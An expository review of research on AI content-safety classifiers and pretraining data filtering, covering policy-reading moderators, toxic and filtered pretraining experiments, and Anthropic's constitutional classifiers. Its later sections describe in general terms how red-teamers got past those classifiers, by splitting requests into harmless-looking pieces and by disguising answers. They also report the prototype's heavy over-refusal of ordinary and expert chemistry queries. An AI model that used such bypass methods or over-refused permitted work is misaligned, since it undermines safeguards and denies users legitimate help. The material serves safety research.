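A classifier has to judge other people's text, so it can't learn just by improving its own answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the best-documented attempt at a classifier that judges text by reading a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares it with the general model it came from, the company's internal tool Safety Reasoner, and GPT-5.

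| Model | Every policy applied correctly | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the general model | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

The scores in the first column make the models look less accurate than they are, because the test gives the model several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if all the labels match. A model that was right about each of ten policies 93% of the time, independently, would score only 48%. Practice at applying policies did help, raising the score by almost 14 percentage points over the general model.

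The 82.9% on the moderation set is slightly higher than the best earlier result that Ilin and colleagues listed, 81.4%, but OpenAI created the moderation set and tested the model with its own internal policies. To get a similar result, other developers would have to write a policy that fits their labels equally well.

Neither public test includes a classifier trained specifically for the task on a large labelled set. OpenAI still recommends considering one for complex risks, because it can be more accurate. Reasoning about every item is also slow and expensive. OpenAI found that having a model read the policy works especially well when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when there are too few examples to train on.

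In practice the company uses both. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers trained on examples scan all the traffic, and Safety Reasoner reviews what they flag. Anything they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner, so the small classifiers limit the recall of the whole system. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total computing power in some launches.

Policy-reading classifiers from 2026 rely on examples more than their purpose suggests. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence. A developer can write a new question without supplying an example, but the team trained the model on 54.1 million samples, of which 45.2 million came from existing text datasets. For another 4.4 million, a language model rewrote safe texts as harmful ones, and the team paired each result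 with a question it matched and a similar question it did not. For example, a text about setting fire to a house might be paired with a question about violence, labelled yes, and one about a related category, labelled no.

*AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a classifier for the actions of AI agents, also reuses one harmful text under different rules. In some of its 10,939 training examples, the developers kept the record of what the agent did and changed the policy, for instance by adding an exception. In others, they kept the policy and changed the record so that the agent refused a task instead of carrying it out. Changing the policy creates a counterfactual pair without anyone writing a second harmful case. *RePolicy* (2026) uses synthetic records of agents to teach a model to pick the relevant policy from a collection that includes decoys.

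For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) states that its data "necessarily include" content that triggers the policies, because the data are meant to test classifiers near the boundary. All of these systems use examples to learn how to apply rules, but they may not need more examples each time the rules change.

### Rules and examples on the same posts

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written rules with examples. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and judged each one themselves under the network's policy. General-purpose models then classified the posts using either the written policy or a set of earlier moderation decisions, which included ten typical posts for each type of violation and ten safe posts.

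| Model | Guidance | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, posts resembling moderated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 | Policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 | Policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
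| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

F1 was nearly the same with and without the examples. Bluesky's own system reached only 0.22 on the random posts, because it caught 12% of the harmful ones. The random set contained only about 27 harmful posts, so small differences there mean little, but the last column is based on almost 350 and shows the same pattern. With the examples, Gemma and GPT caught more harmful posts but also flagged more harmless ones, which might suit a first-stage filter. The examples also made Gemma about 6.5 times slower and raised GPT's costs 32-fold, since the models have to process all the example posts each time.

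The experiment put about a hundred examples in a prompt, which is very different from training on tens of thousands, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's remark about trained classifiers. It does suggest that a written policy helps an already capable model at least as much as a modest set of examples does.

Extra safety training didn't help. Llama Guard 4, a successor to Meta's classifier, had an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts when given the Bluesky policy, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct. Its developers had measured an F1 of 0.913 on categories they designed separately from the training categories. Their test used synthetic text and short questions like those in Shieldstral's training, which may explain part of the difference. The low base rate explains another part, since fewer than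 3% of the random posts were harmful.

### What the model already knows

Critics can object that these experiments don't replace examples, because a rule may only point a model to a concept it learned from harmful text in pretraining.

The evidence mostly supports this objection. Mu and colleagues had models of four sizes judge the same kind of propositions. The smallest was right 44% of the time, no better than guessing, while the largest was right 94% of the time. The written rules can't explain that difference. Bai and colleagues also found that larger models were better at picking the less harmful of two answers. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest did almost as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

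Pretraining can teach a model harmful behaviour as well as useful knowledge. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained with deliberative alignment to the base model, the version before safety training.

Defenders of written rules can reply that developers need no new harmful material, because the pretraining text already exists and writing another rule adds nothing to it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released policies for protecting teenagers as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, so other companies could use them without first collecting harmful conversations with children. A chatbot can also follow a new rule without further training. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) describes a method that adds the safety rules near the end of a model's reasoning and has the model check its plan against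 all its instructions before it answers.

This reply is convincing for a new rule about a familiar type of harm. It is weaker for the training methods, which all needed new harmful requests, and for testing, since a developer can't measure recall without harmful cases. It also depends on the pretraining text covering that harm. Developers might want to remove some of that text, such as detailed weapons research. The next section covers how much a model can still recognise afterwards.

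### Vague rules, new harms and borderline cases

A short rule tends to make a model overcautious. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only Bluesky's brief definitions of each violation, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. But adding more rules of the same general type may not reduce harm. In the Constitutional AI experiments, increasing the number of principles made the revised answers more varied but no less harmful. Long policies pose a different problem, since Gemma and Qwen each left about half of the 177 rules uncited when asked to justify their decisions with passages from the policy.

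Some harms are also hard to describe in detail. Mu and colleagues chose behaviour they could break into simple true-or-false statements, and they expect the method to be harder to use for subjective qualities. For example, it is easy to check whether a response contains an apology, but not whether it encourages an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot.

When a new harm appears, people can write rules faster than they can collect training examples. Wu and colleagues point to an AI agent called OpenClaw, for which governments issued safety policies before anyone had assembled good training data. But the model that writes the training requests may have learned little about a new danger, and Wu and colleagues warn that its requests can then be trivial or noisy. A moderation classifier trained on older harms may also miss relevant conversations. A broad principle might cover a harm nobody has foreseen,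 but it relies on the model's judgment, and more specific rules cover fewer unforeseen harms.

The rules may also be wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, considers the method good at making a model follow a fixed set of rules, but treats choosing rules that people would want it to follow as a separate problem. Because a model helps to judge its own training answers, training could reinforce an early mistake. The attacks that o1 resisted were also designed for models that don't reason about a policy, so resisting them is weaker evidence that it would resist attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. A reader's comment on the post adds that a rule against causing some outcome doesn't specify what to do when an action has only a small chance of causing it.

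Borderline cases remain difficult even with a detailed policy. Majumdar and colleagues agreed well on the posts overall, with a kappa of 0.81. Two of them also independently judged which model's decision was better on posts where Gemma and Qwen had disagreed under the same policy, and their kappa fell to 0.27. They agreed only 40% of the time when one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe. One post made a crude sexual insult about Christ. Gemma labelled it intolerance and Qwen labelled it rude, each citing a part of the policy that fitted. One annotator accepted both answers, while the other preferred Gemma's. Labelled examples wouldn't settle a case like this either, because someone would first have to decide on the label.

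## Pretraining experiments with and without harmful text

A chatbot that can apply a written rule about harm has usually been trained on plenty of harmful text during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of text taken mostly from the web. To find out whether it needed that text, researchers have to train models from scratch on different amounts of it. This is expensive, so most of the models are small. Adding toxic text made some models easier to control, while removing text about dangerous biology made others safer, so the results look contradictory at first.

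### Adding toxic text in measured amounts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text mixed with toxic posts from 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. They trained each version twice, on 20 to 26 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

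Models pretrained on data with a larger share of 4chan text, up to 20%, generated more toxic text. They were also better at distinguishing toxic from harmless text, and a moderate amount of 4chan data raised scores on a test of general knowledge.

The team then used activation steering, which Deshpande and colleagues had used to produce bad answers, to reduce toxicity. They picked 30 small components whose activity separated toxic text from harmless text well, and shifted that activity away from the toxic side while the model wrote. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan in the training data rose to 10%. Beyond 10%, toxicity rose again but stayed lower than in the steered model trained on clean text.

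The table compares the 0% and 10% models. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of their responses to two sets of prompts from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means steering has damaged its general ability more.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
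| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

At every steering strength, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model. But medium and strong steering also raised its loss more, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar losses. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it had a lower loss. The 4chan model with medium steering had almost the same loss as the clean model with strong steering, and was far less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on the other test. The 4chan model's advantage is therefore clearest with weak steering.

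The benefit of including 4chan data in pretraining also depended on the training method used afterward. The data barely helped when the models were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) on good answers to imitate. Toxicity on ToxiGen was then 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the 10% model. With training on pairs of better and worse answers, the figures were 38.9 and 27.5. The team also ran an automated attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. That difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

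Li and colleagues explain the main result by how separately the model represents toxicity. A network represents each concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If *v* is a direction of length 1, the entanglement of concept *i* is its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

entanglement of *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|

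A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Steering against a highly entangled concept also changes whatever overlaps with it. In a tiny network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and their entanglement fell sharply as the team added examples of them. Filtered web text contains little toxicity, so toxicity may share its direction with something common and useful.

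The evidence from the language models is less direct. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise toxic text. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. Probes on more of its components were also unusually accurate, which matters because steering uses only the best components. However, steering at a given medium or strong setting damaged the 4chan model's other abilities about twice as much, when it should have damaged them less if toxicity were simply less entangled. Steering also removed more toxicity from that model, so the same setting may not be equivalent in the two models, and reduced entanglement remains a plausible hypothesis.

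### Training on safe text alone

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested what happens without any text that looks harmful. Classifiers scored web passages from 0 for safe to 5 for most harmful, and the team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They also had a language model turn the harmful passages into three kinds of new text:

- Passages with scores of 1 to 3 became explanations with added context. A web page showing a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.
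- Passages with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons.
- The refusals in turn became articles that teach a moral lesson.

Finally, the team inserted a special tag at random points in passages scored as unsafe, so the model learned to predict the tag near harmful text. When the finished model writes, a program compares several possible continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

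Every model then had ordinary chat training, including examples of refusals, followed by fine-tuning on school maths problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens refusals, and customers routinely do it. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
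| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 23.0% |
| The same, with tags used to choose continuations | 8.3% |

Maini and colleagues show in a chart that, before the maths training, the standard model complied with 1.6% of harmful requests, while the models trained on the full set of new text complied with 0.7% or fewer. A developer who tested the models only then would have seen hardly any difference.

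The model trained only on safe text did worst. Maini and colleagues suggest that it never learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because its training data contained none. But it trailed the unfiltered model by only five points, and removing text also removes facts, so lack of exposure to harm may not be the only cause. Training on rewritten text brought the larger improvements. The model could learn about harmful subjects without the original wording, but someone still had to collect the originals and use a model to rewrite them.

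*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, repeated the experiment at the same size but varied the timing. They trained models on safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, and used the rewritten text, refusals and tags for the rest. Before any chat training, the model trained only on safe text was again the least safe. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those given the new material after 20% or 60% of the tokens. When the tags steered generation, models given it from the start did best, and probes also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in those models. The safe-only model saw neither refusals nor harmful subjects, so this comparison can't show which of the two it needed.

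### Leaving out a technical subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep a model from learning harmful information in the first place. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Attackers can usually undo a refusal learned in chat training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, because the model still has the underlying knowledge.

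Researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. The filter had two stages. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and a program flagged any web document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier then processed the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

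The test used published multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so the team removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

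The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers covering the missing material, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't very many in absolute terms. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data than paying for computing, since the research documents and test questions used in the study had cost more than $200,000 to make.

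A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. When the team put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered ones. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstract this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Adding false information about the subject to the training text gave no clear benefit. It often increased the filtered models' scores, perhaps because familiarity with the vocabulary helped them guess.

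Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed it from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the medical words and phrases within them. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical words predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. A model trained without the medical documents did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

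The study also measured how much a filtered model can still recognise. Probes could tell medical words from other words almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. The models were then trained to refuse health questions and answer others. The model pretrained on data with medical words removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model pretrained on data with whole documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

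Rathi and Radford think the filtered models learn to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is much easier than judging whether something is toxic. The filtered models did have trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without any virology could therefore probably learn to refuse the whole subject, but it might not distinguish a question about a vaccine from one about a weapon.

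### Warnings that teach the mistake

One way to include harmful text would be to label it clearly as something to avoid. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with insecure code. He fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary code mixed with one of several forms of material about security flaws. He then asked the model for programs that could contain such flaws, such as database queries, and counted how many did.

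| Added training material | Insecure programs |
|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code, with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in news and fiction | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

The warnings made almost no difference. The model trained on them reproduced the warning in every output, so it had learned to write a warning followed by the bad code. Enkhbayar then examined a 2-billion-parameter model and found that a component associated with running code was about equally active whether or not the insecure code came with a warning. Telling the fine-tuned model to write secure code didn't help, but telling it that its training might be compromised did. A developer would have to know about the problem to do that. Retraining with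 certain components switched off also removed the behaviour.

All the percentages are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that he counted about 30 programs per row. If so, the difference between warned and unwarned code could be chance, and so could the apparent effect of the descriptions, which would be ten insecure programs against five. The jump from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large to be chance. The experiment covers only code and only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and he says the effect of scale is unknown. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a related result about whether models discount text they have reason to distrust. A Llama model rated many training documents as very likely machine-written, but still changed its beliefs when researchers trained it on them.

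The tags in Safety Pretraining closely resemble these warnings, yet they coincided with a large fall in harmful answers. Both models learned to associate a marker with harmful content, but the results differed because of how the developers used the markers. Enkhbayar's model was free to produce both the marker and the harmful content, while Maini and colleagues' program checked for the marker and discarded text that seemed to lead to it. When they added the tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the maths training, compared with about 8% when they put them in the pretraining text.

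The rest of their material described the harmful content in rewritten passages or showed harmful requests being refused in dialogues, rather than repeating the content under a warning. A model trained to predict the next word learns from such dialogues to predict a refusal, whereas the model trained on Enkhbayar's examples learned to predict insecure code. Developers who want to show a model what to avoid should therefore put the desired response where the model will imitate it, and leave out any harmful detail they wouldn't want repeated.

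### Stories about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger test of imitation, again with 6.9-billion-parameter models and 550 billion tokens. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, using a list of terms. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

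The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and asked it questions that offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one. They had used some of these questions to generate the synthetic documents and kept the others separate.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, questions used for the documents | Harmful choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
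| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the bad examples helped, but adding good ones helped much more. The good documents often included harmful content, as Maini and colleagues' refusals do, because they described the tempting action and explained why the AI rejected it. The filtered text contained few examples of an AI facing such a choice, so the model trained only on that text had rarely encountered one.

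After chat training, the model with added bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues found, where early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to remove later. The model with added good examples still made the fewest harmful choices. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model, but its average score on seven tests of general ability was a few points lower. Each model was trained only once, and the models only had to pick one of two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

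### Recognising, knowing and imitating

These findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Li and colleagues measured how easily a developer could suppress a way of speaking, which depends on the model recognising it. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model had learned certain facts. Enkhbayar measured whether a model imitated its training text. The same text can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. For example, training on 4chan text made models more toxic but also better at detecting toxicity.

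O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering training data works better for keeping out harmful knowledge than for preventing harmful tendencies. A model can insult someone using everyday words, so removing abusive posts leaves it able to be abusive but less able to recognize abuse. Details of how to make a virus more infectious appear in relatively few documents, and a model can't easily guess them. In support, they tested Safety Pretraining's filtered models and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

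The results from Tice and colleagues don't fit this division perfectly, because making harmful choices is a tendency and filtering reduced it. However, their questions described both actions, so the models didn't have to recognise a danger on their own, and the filtering mainly removed a pattern they could imitate.

Filtering harmful images out of the training data does not always stop a model from producing them when they can be made from harmless parts. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained with no unsafe images still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time, apparently by combining things they had learned from safe images. Further training on only safe images raised this to 25.3%.

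On this evidence, toxic speech is the clearest case of a harm that training data should cover. Harassment, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm probably belong in the same group because they also use ordinary language and depend on context, but these experiments didn't test them separately. That coverage can come from rewritten passages and refusals, which worked better than unfiltered text in Safety Pretraining. Detailed methods for making biological weapons are the best candidates for removal, and chemical and nuclear weapons may be similar. Insecure code is harder to classify. A useful programming model needs training data about databases, and Enkhbayar's model wrote some insecure programs before he gave it any examples of them, so adding examples of secure code looks more promising than filtering.

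A developer can also give different models different knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their small filtering classifier on expert-labelled documents about the subject they kept from the main model. This filtering makes the main model safer to release, but it still requires sensitive documents and people who can label them.

### From small models to frontier ones

The largest of these models has 6.9 billion parameters, and Tice and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. Several results could change with model size. The best share of 4chan data was 10% for a model trained on about 22 billion tokens. A frontier model is trained on so much text that even a tiny share of 4chan data would contain a huge number of toxic posts, and the experiment can't show whether the share or the number matters.

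Evidence is mixed on whether filtering works better for larger models. Rathi and Radford found that it removed more ability from larger models, but that these models also needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to regain it. They note that models that learn efficiently may pick up a subject from the few passages a filter misses. A much more capable model might also look up missing facts or work them out from related science, and O'Brien and colleagues' models were too weak to test whether a model could work them out. Their multiple-choice questions measure knowledge of background facts, which is far from the ability to plan and carry out laboratory work.

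The experiments also differ from large developers' current practice in the training that follows pretraining. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, constitutional methods or deliberative alignment, and Safety Pretraining used a fairly simple mix of example conversations. More thorough training might make up for a lack of exposure to harmful text, or it might work better on a model that already represents harm clearly.

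Developers of current models already filter pretraining text, though these questions are still open. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from its pretraining text and plans to add detection for individual harms. The experiments suggest that the company should decide separately for each harm whether to remove, rewrite or keep the text.

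## Deployed classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Since May 2025, Anthropic has tried to stop people from getting help with weapons of mass destruction by running classifiers, trained mainly on synthetic text, alongside some of its Claude models. Ordinary customers use these models every day, and the company pays outsiders to attack them, so the classifiers face conditions that no laboratory experiment reproduces. Developers can hardly use real examples for this kind of harm, because genuine requests seem to be very rare, governments keep much of the expert knowledge secret, and a company that collected working instructions would add to the danger.

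### From rules to training data

The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2025. Like Constitutional AI, it starts with a written constitution, but it uses the rules to generate training data for separate classifiers and leaves the chatbot unchanged. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a subject. The team focused on these because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong.

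The classifiers learn from data that the team builds in six steps:

1. People write the rules. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful topics include acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. A much longer list of permitted topics covers everyday chemistry, ordinary requests such as gardening advice, and crimes that have nothing to do with chemistry, which this classifier is meant to ignore.
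2. A helpful-only model writes queries on all these topics, then writes harmful and harmless answers.
3. Another model removes accidental refusals, because a refusal labelled as harmful would mislead the classifier.
4. Programs multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, often several at once. This is called data augmentation.
5. In automated red teaming, the helpful-only model reads descriptions of known techniques and invents new attacks, some of them spread over several messages.
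6. The team adds pools of harmless queries and answers, which it collected from contractors and not from customers.

The method therefore produces a lot of harmful text. Anthropic's own model writes answers about chemical weapons, so nobody has to collect them from criminals, but a classifier that checks answers can't learn without them. The helpful-only model also answered the test questions, because the graders needed to know what a full answer would contain. Sharma and colleagues don't describe checking whether the harmful training answers were scientifically correct. A classifier may not need correct answers, since a faulty recipe looks much like a working one. If so, a developer could make the collection less dangerous by filling it with errors, but Sharma and colleagues did not test this.

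The classifiers are themselves language models with extra training. One reads the user's message. The other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and, after each token, estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. If this estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. The system never restarts a stopped answer, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on that number from the beginning can be unstable, so the team introduced it gradually:

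estimate = (1 − *ω*) × current score + *ω* × highest score so far

The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. If the scores so far are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and *ω* is 0.5, the estimate after the third token is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. In a check on 10,000 answers to attacks, the finished system let harmful information through in about 1.2% of cases before stopping the answer.

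### A prototype that refused too much

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took part actively. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could be between about 3,200 and 7,400. They had to get answers to ten questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gave. When the graders required similar detail, the most successful person got six answers.

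The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A classifier this strict will stop many attacks whatever it was trained on, so the result is weak evidence of the synthetic examples' quality. The people whose reports scored best mostly reworded the questions to seem harmless, or drew out very long answers that earned points for general information. Sharma and colleagues think these people exploited weaknesses in the grading more than weaknesses in the classifiers.

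They also estimated what partial success would be worth to an attacker. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, and a full answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step while a half-detailed one gives 50%. If the attacker gets full answers 60% of the time and half-detailed ones otherwise, the average chance per step is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing all 50 steps is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) without the classifiers and about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰) with them. This assumes that the steps are independent and that attackers get no second attempts. Real attackers can ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes, so the calculation probably overstates the protection, as Sharma and colleagues partly acknowledge.

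For the next version, the team limited the task to chemical weapons, greatly expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. It tested this version on 5,681 attacks that used techniques missing from the training data. The guarded chatbot refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same chatbot with only its own safety training. On 5,000 randomly chosen real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

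Most of the attacks in this test were still machine-generated variations on ten questions, and the team kept only those that worked on a helpful-only model. The harmless text was more realistic, and the results depended heavily on which text the team used.

| Harmless test material | Wrongly blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
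| Real users' chemistry questions | 3.4% more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions from a general exam set | 1.5% |
| Expert-level chemistry questions | 26.05% |

A research chemist might find this system unusable, though a customer who never discusses chemistry would hardly notice it. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the technical questions at the same level of protection. The errors may therefore come from limited capability in chemistry, which more examples of harmful requests would not necessarily improve.

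### Examples against descriptions

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether they needed a training set. They gave the general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a prompt that described what to flag. One version had only the description (zero-shot prompting), another reasoned step by step before deciding, and a third also read 32 labelled examples from the training set (32-shot prompting). Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, but the trained classifiers still blocked more attacks than any prompted version, even though the team had built them from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trained classifiers also caused the smallest rise in refusals and cost the least to run.

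Classifiers trained on larger portions of the synthetic set caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. Using more kinds of augmentation generally had the same effect.

In the Bluesky study, by contrast, about a hundred examples gave almost no improvement over a written policy. The most likely reason for the difference is that Bluesky's users mostly weren't disguising their posts, while every attack in Anthropic's test was an attempt to get past a safeguard. A rule can define a chemical weapon without preparing a model for the many ways of hiding a question about one. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to written rules, because the prompt was only a few hundred words long and left out the long list of permitted topics, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. A newer model given the whole constitution might close much of the gap, though probably at a higher cost per message.

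Adding the synthetic harmless examples to the contractors' pool improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. This makes sense because the team sets the threshold to keep the false positive rate under a cap. A classifier that flags permitted chemistry as weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay under the cap, so it misses more attacks. Removing any one group of permitted topics, including the unrelated crimes, made the classifiers worse.

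Machine-generated attacks were less dependable as training data. They improved the prototype, but the team left them out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them resembled forbidden requests so closely that the labels were unreliable. Attacks by people were not always better training data, though. In early experiments, what a chatbot learned from successful red-team attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

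A model that had only been pretrained made a better classifier than one that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the safety-trained model had learned a broader idea of harm and treated any discussion of explosives, for example, as forbidden. Like written rules, the synthetic examples seem to work mostly by directing knowledge the model already has from pretraining. The main exception is the jailbreak techniques, which people had discovered by attacking real systems.

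### Judging the question and the answer together

Further attacks exposed a weakness that better examples might not have fixed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that one bug bounty on the first system found a universal jailbreak. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described two general types of attack that had got through. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Others made the chatbot disguise its answer so that it looked harmful only when read with the question, which the classifier that checked answers never saw.

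The team replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The existing input classifier already did this well, so the team needed no new kind of training example. Running the exchange classifier on all traffic took 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only about 10% of traffic.

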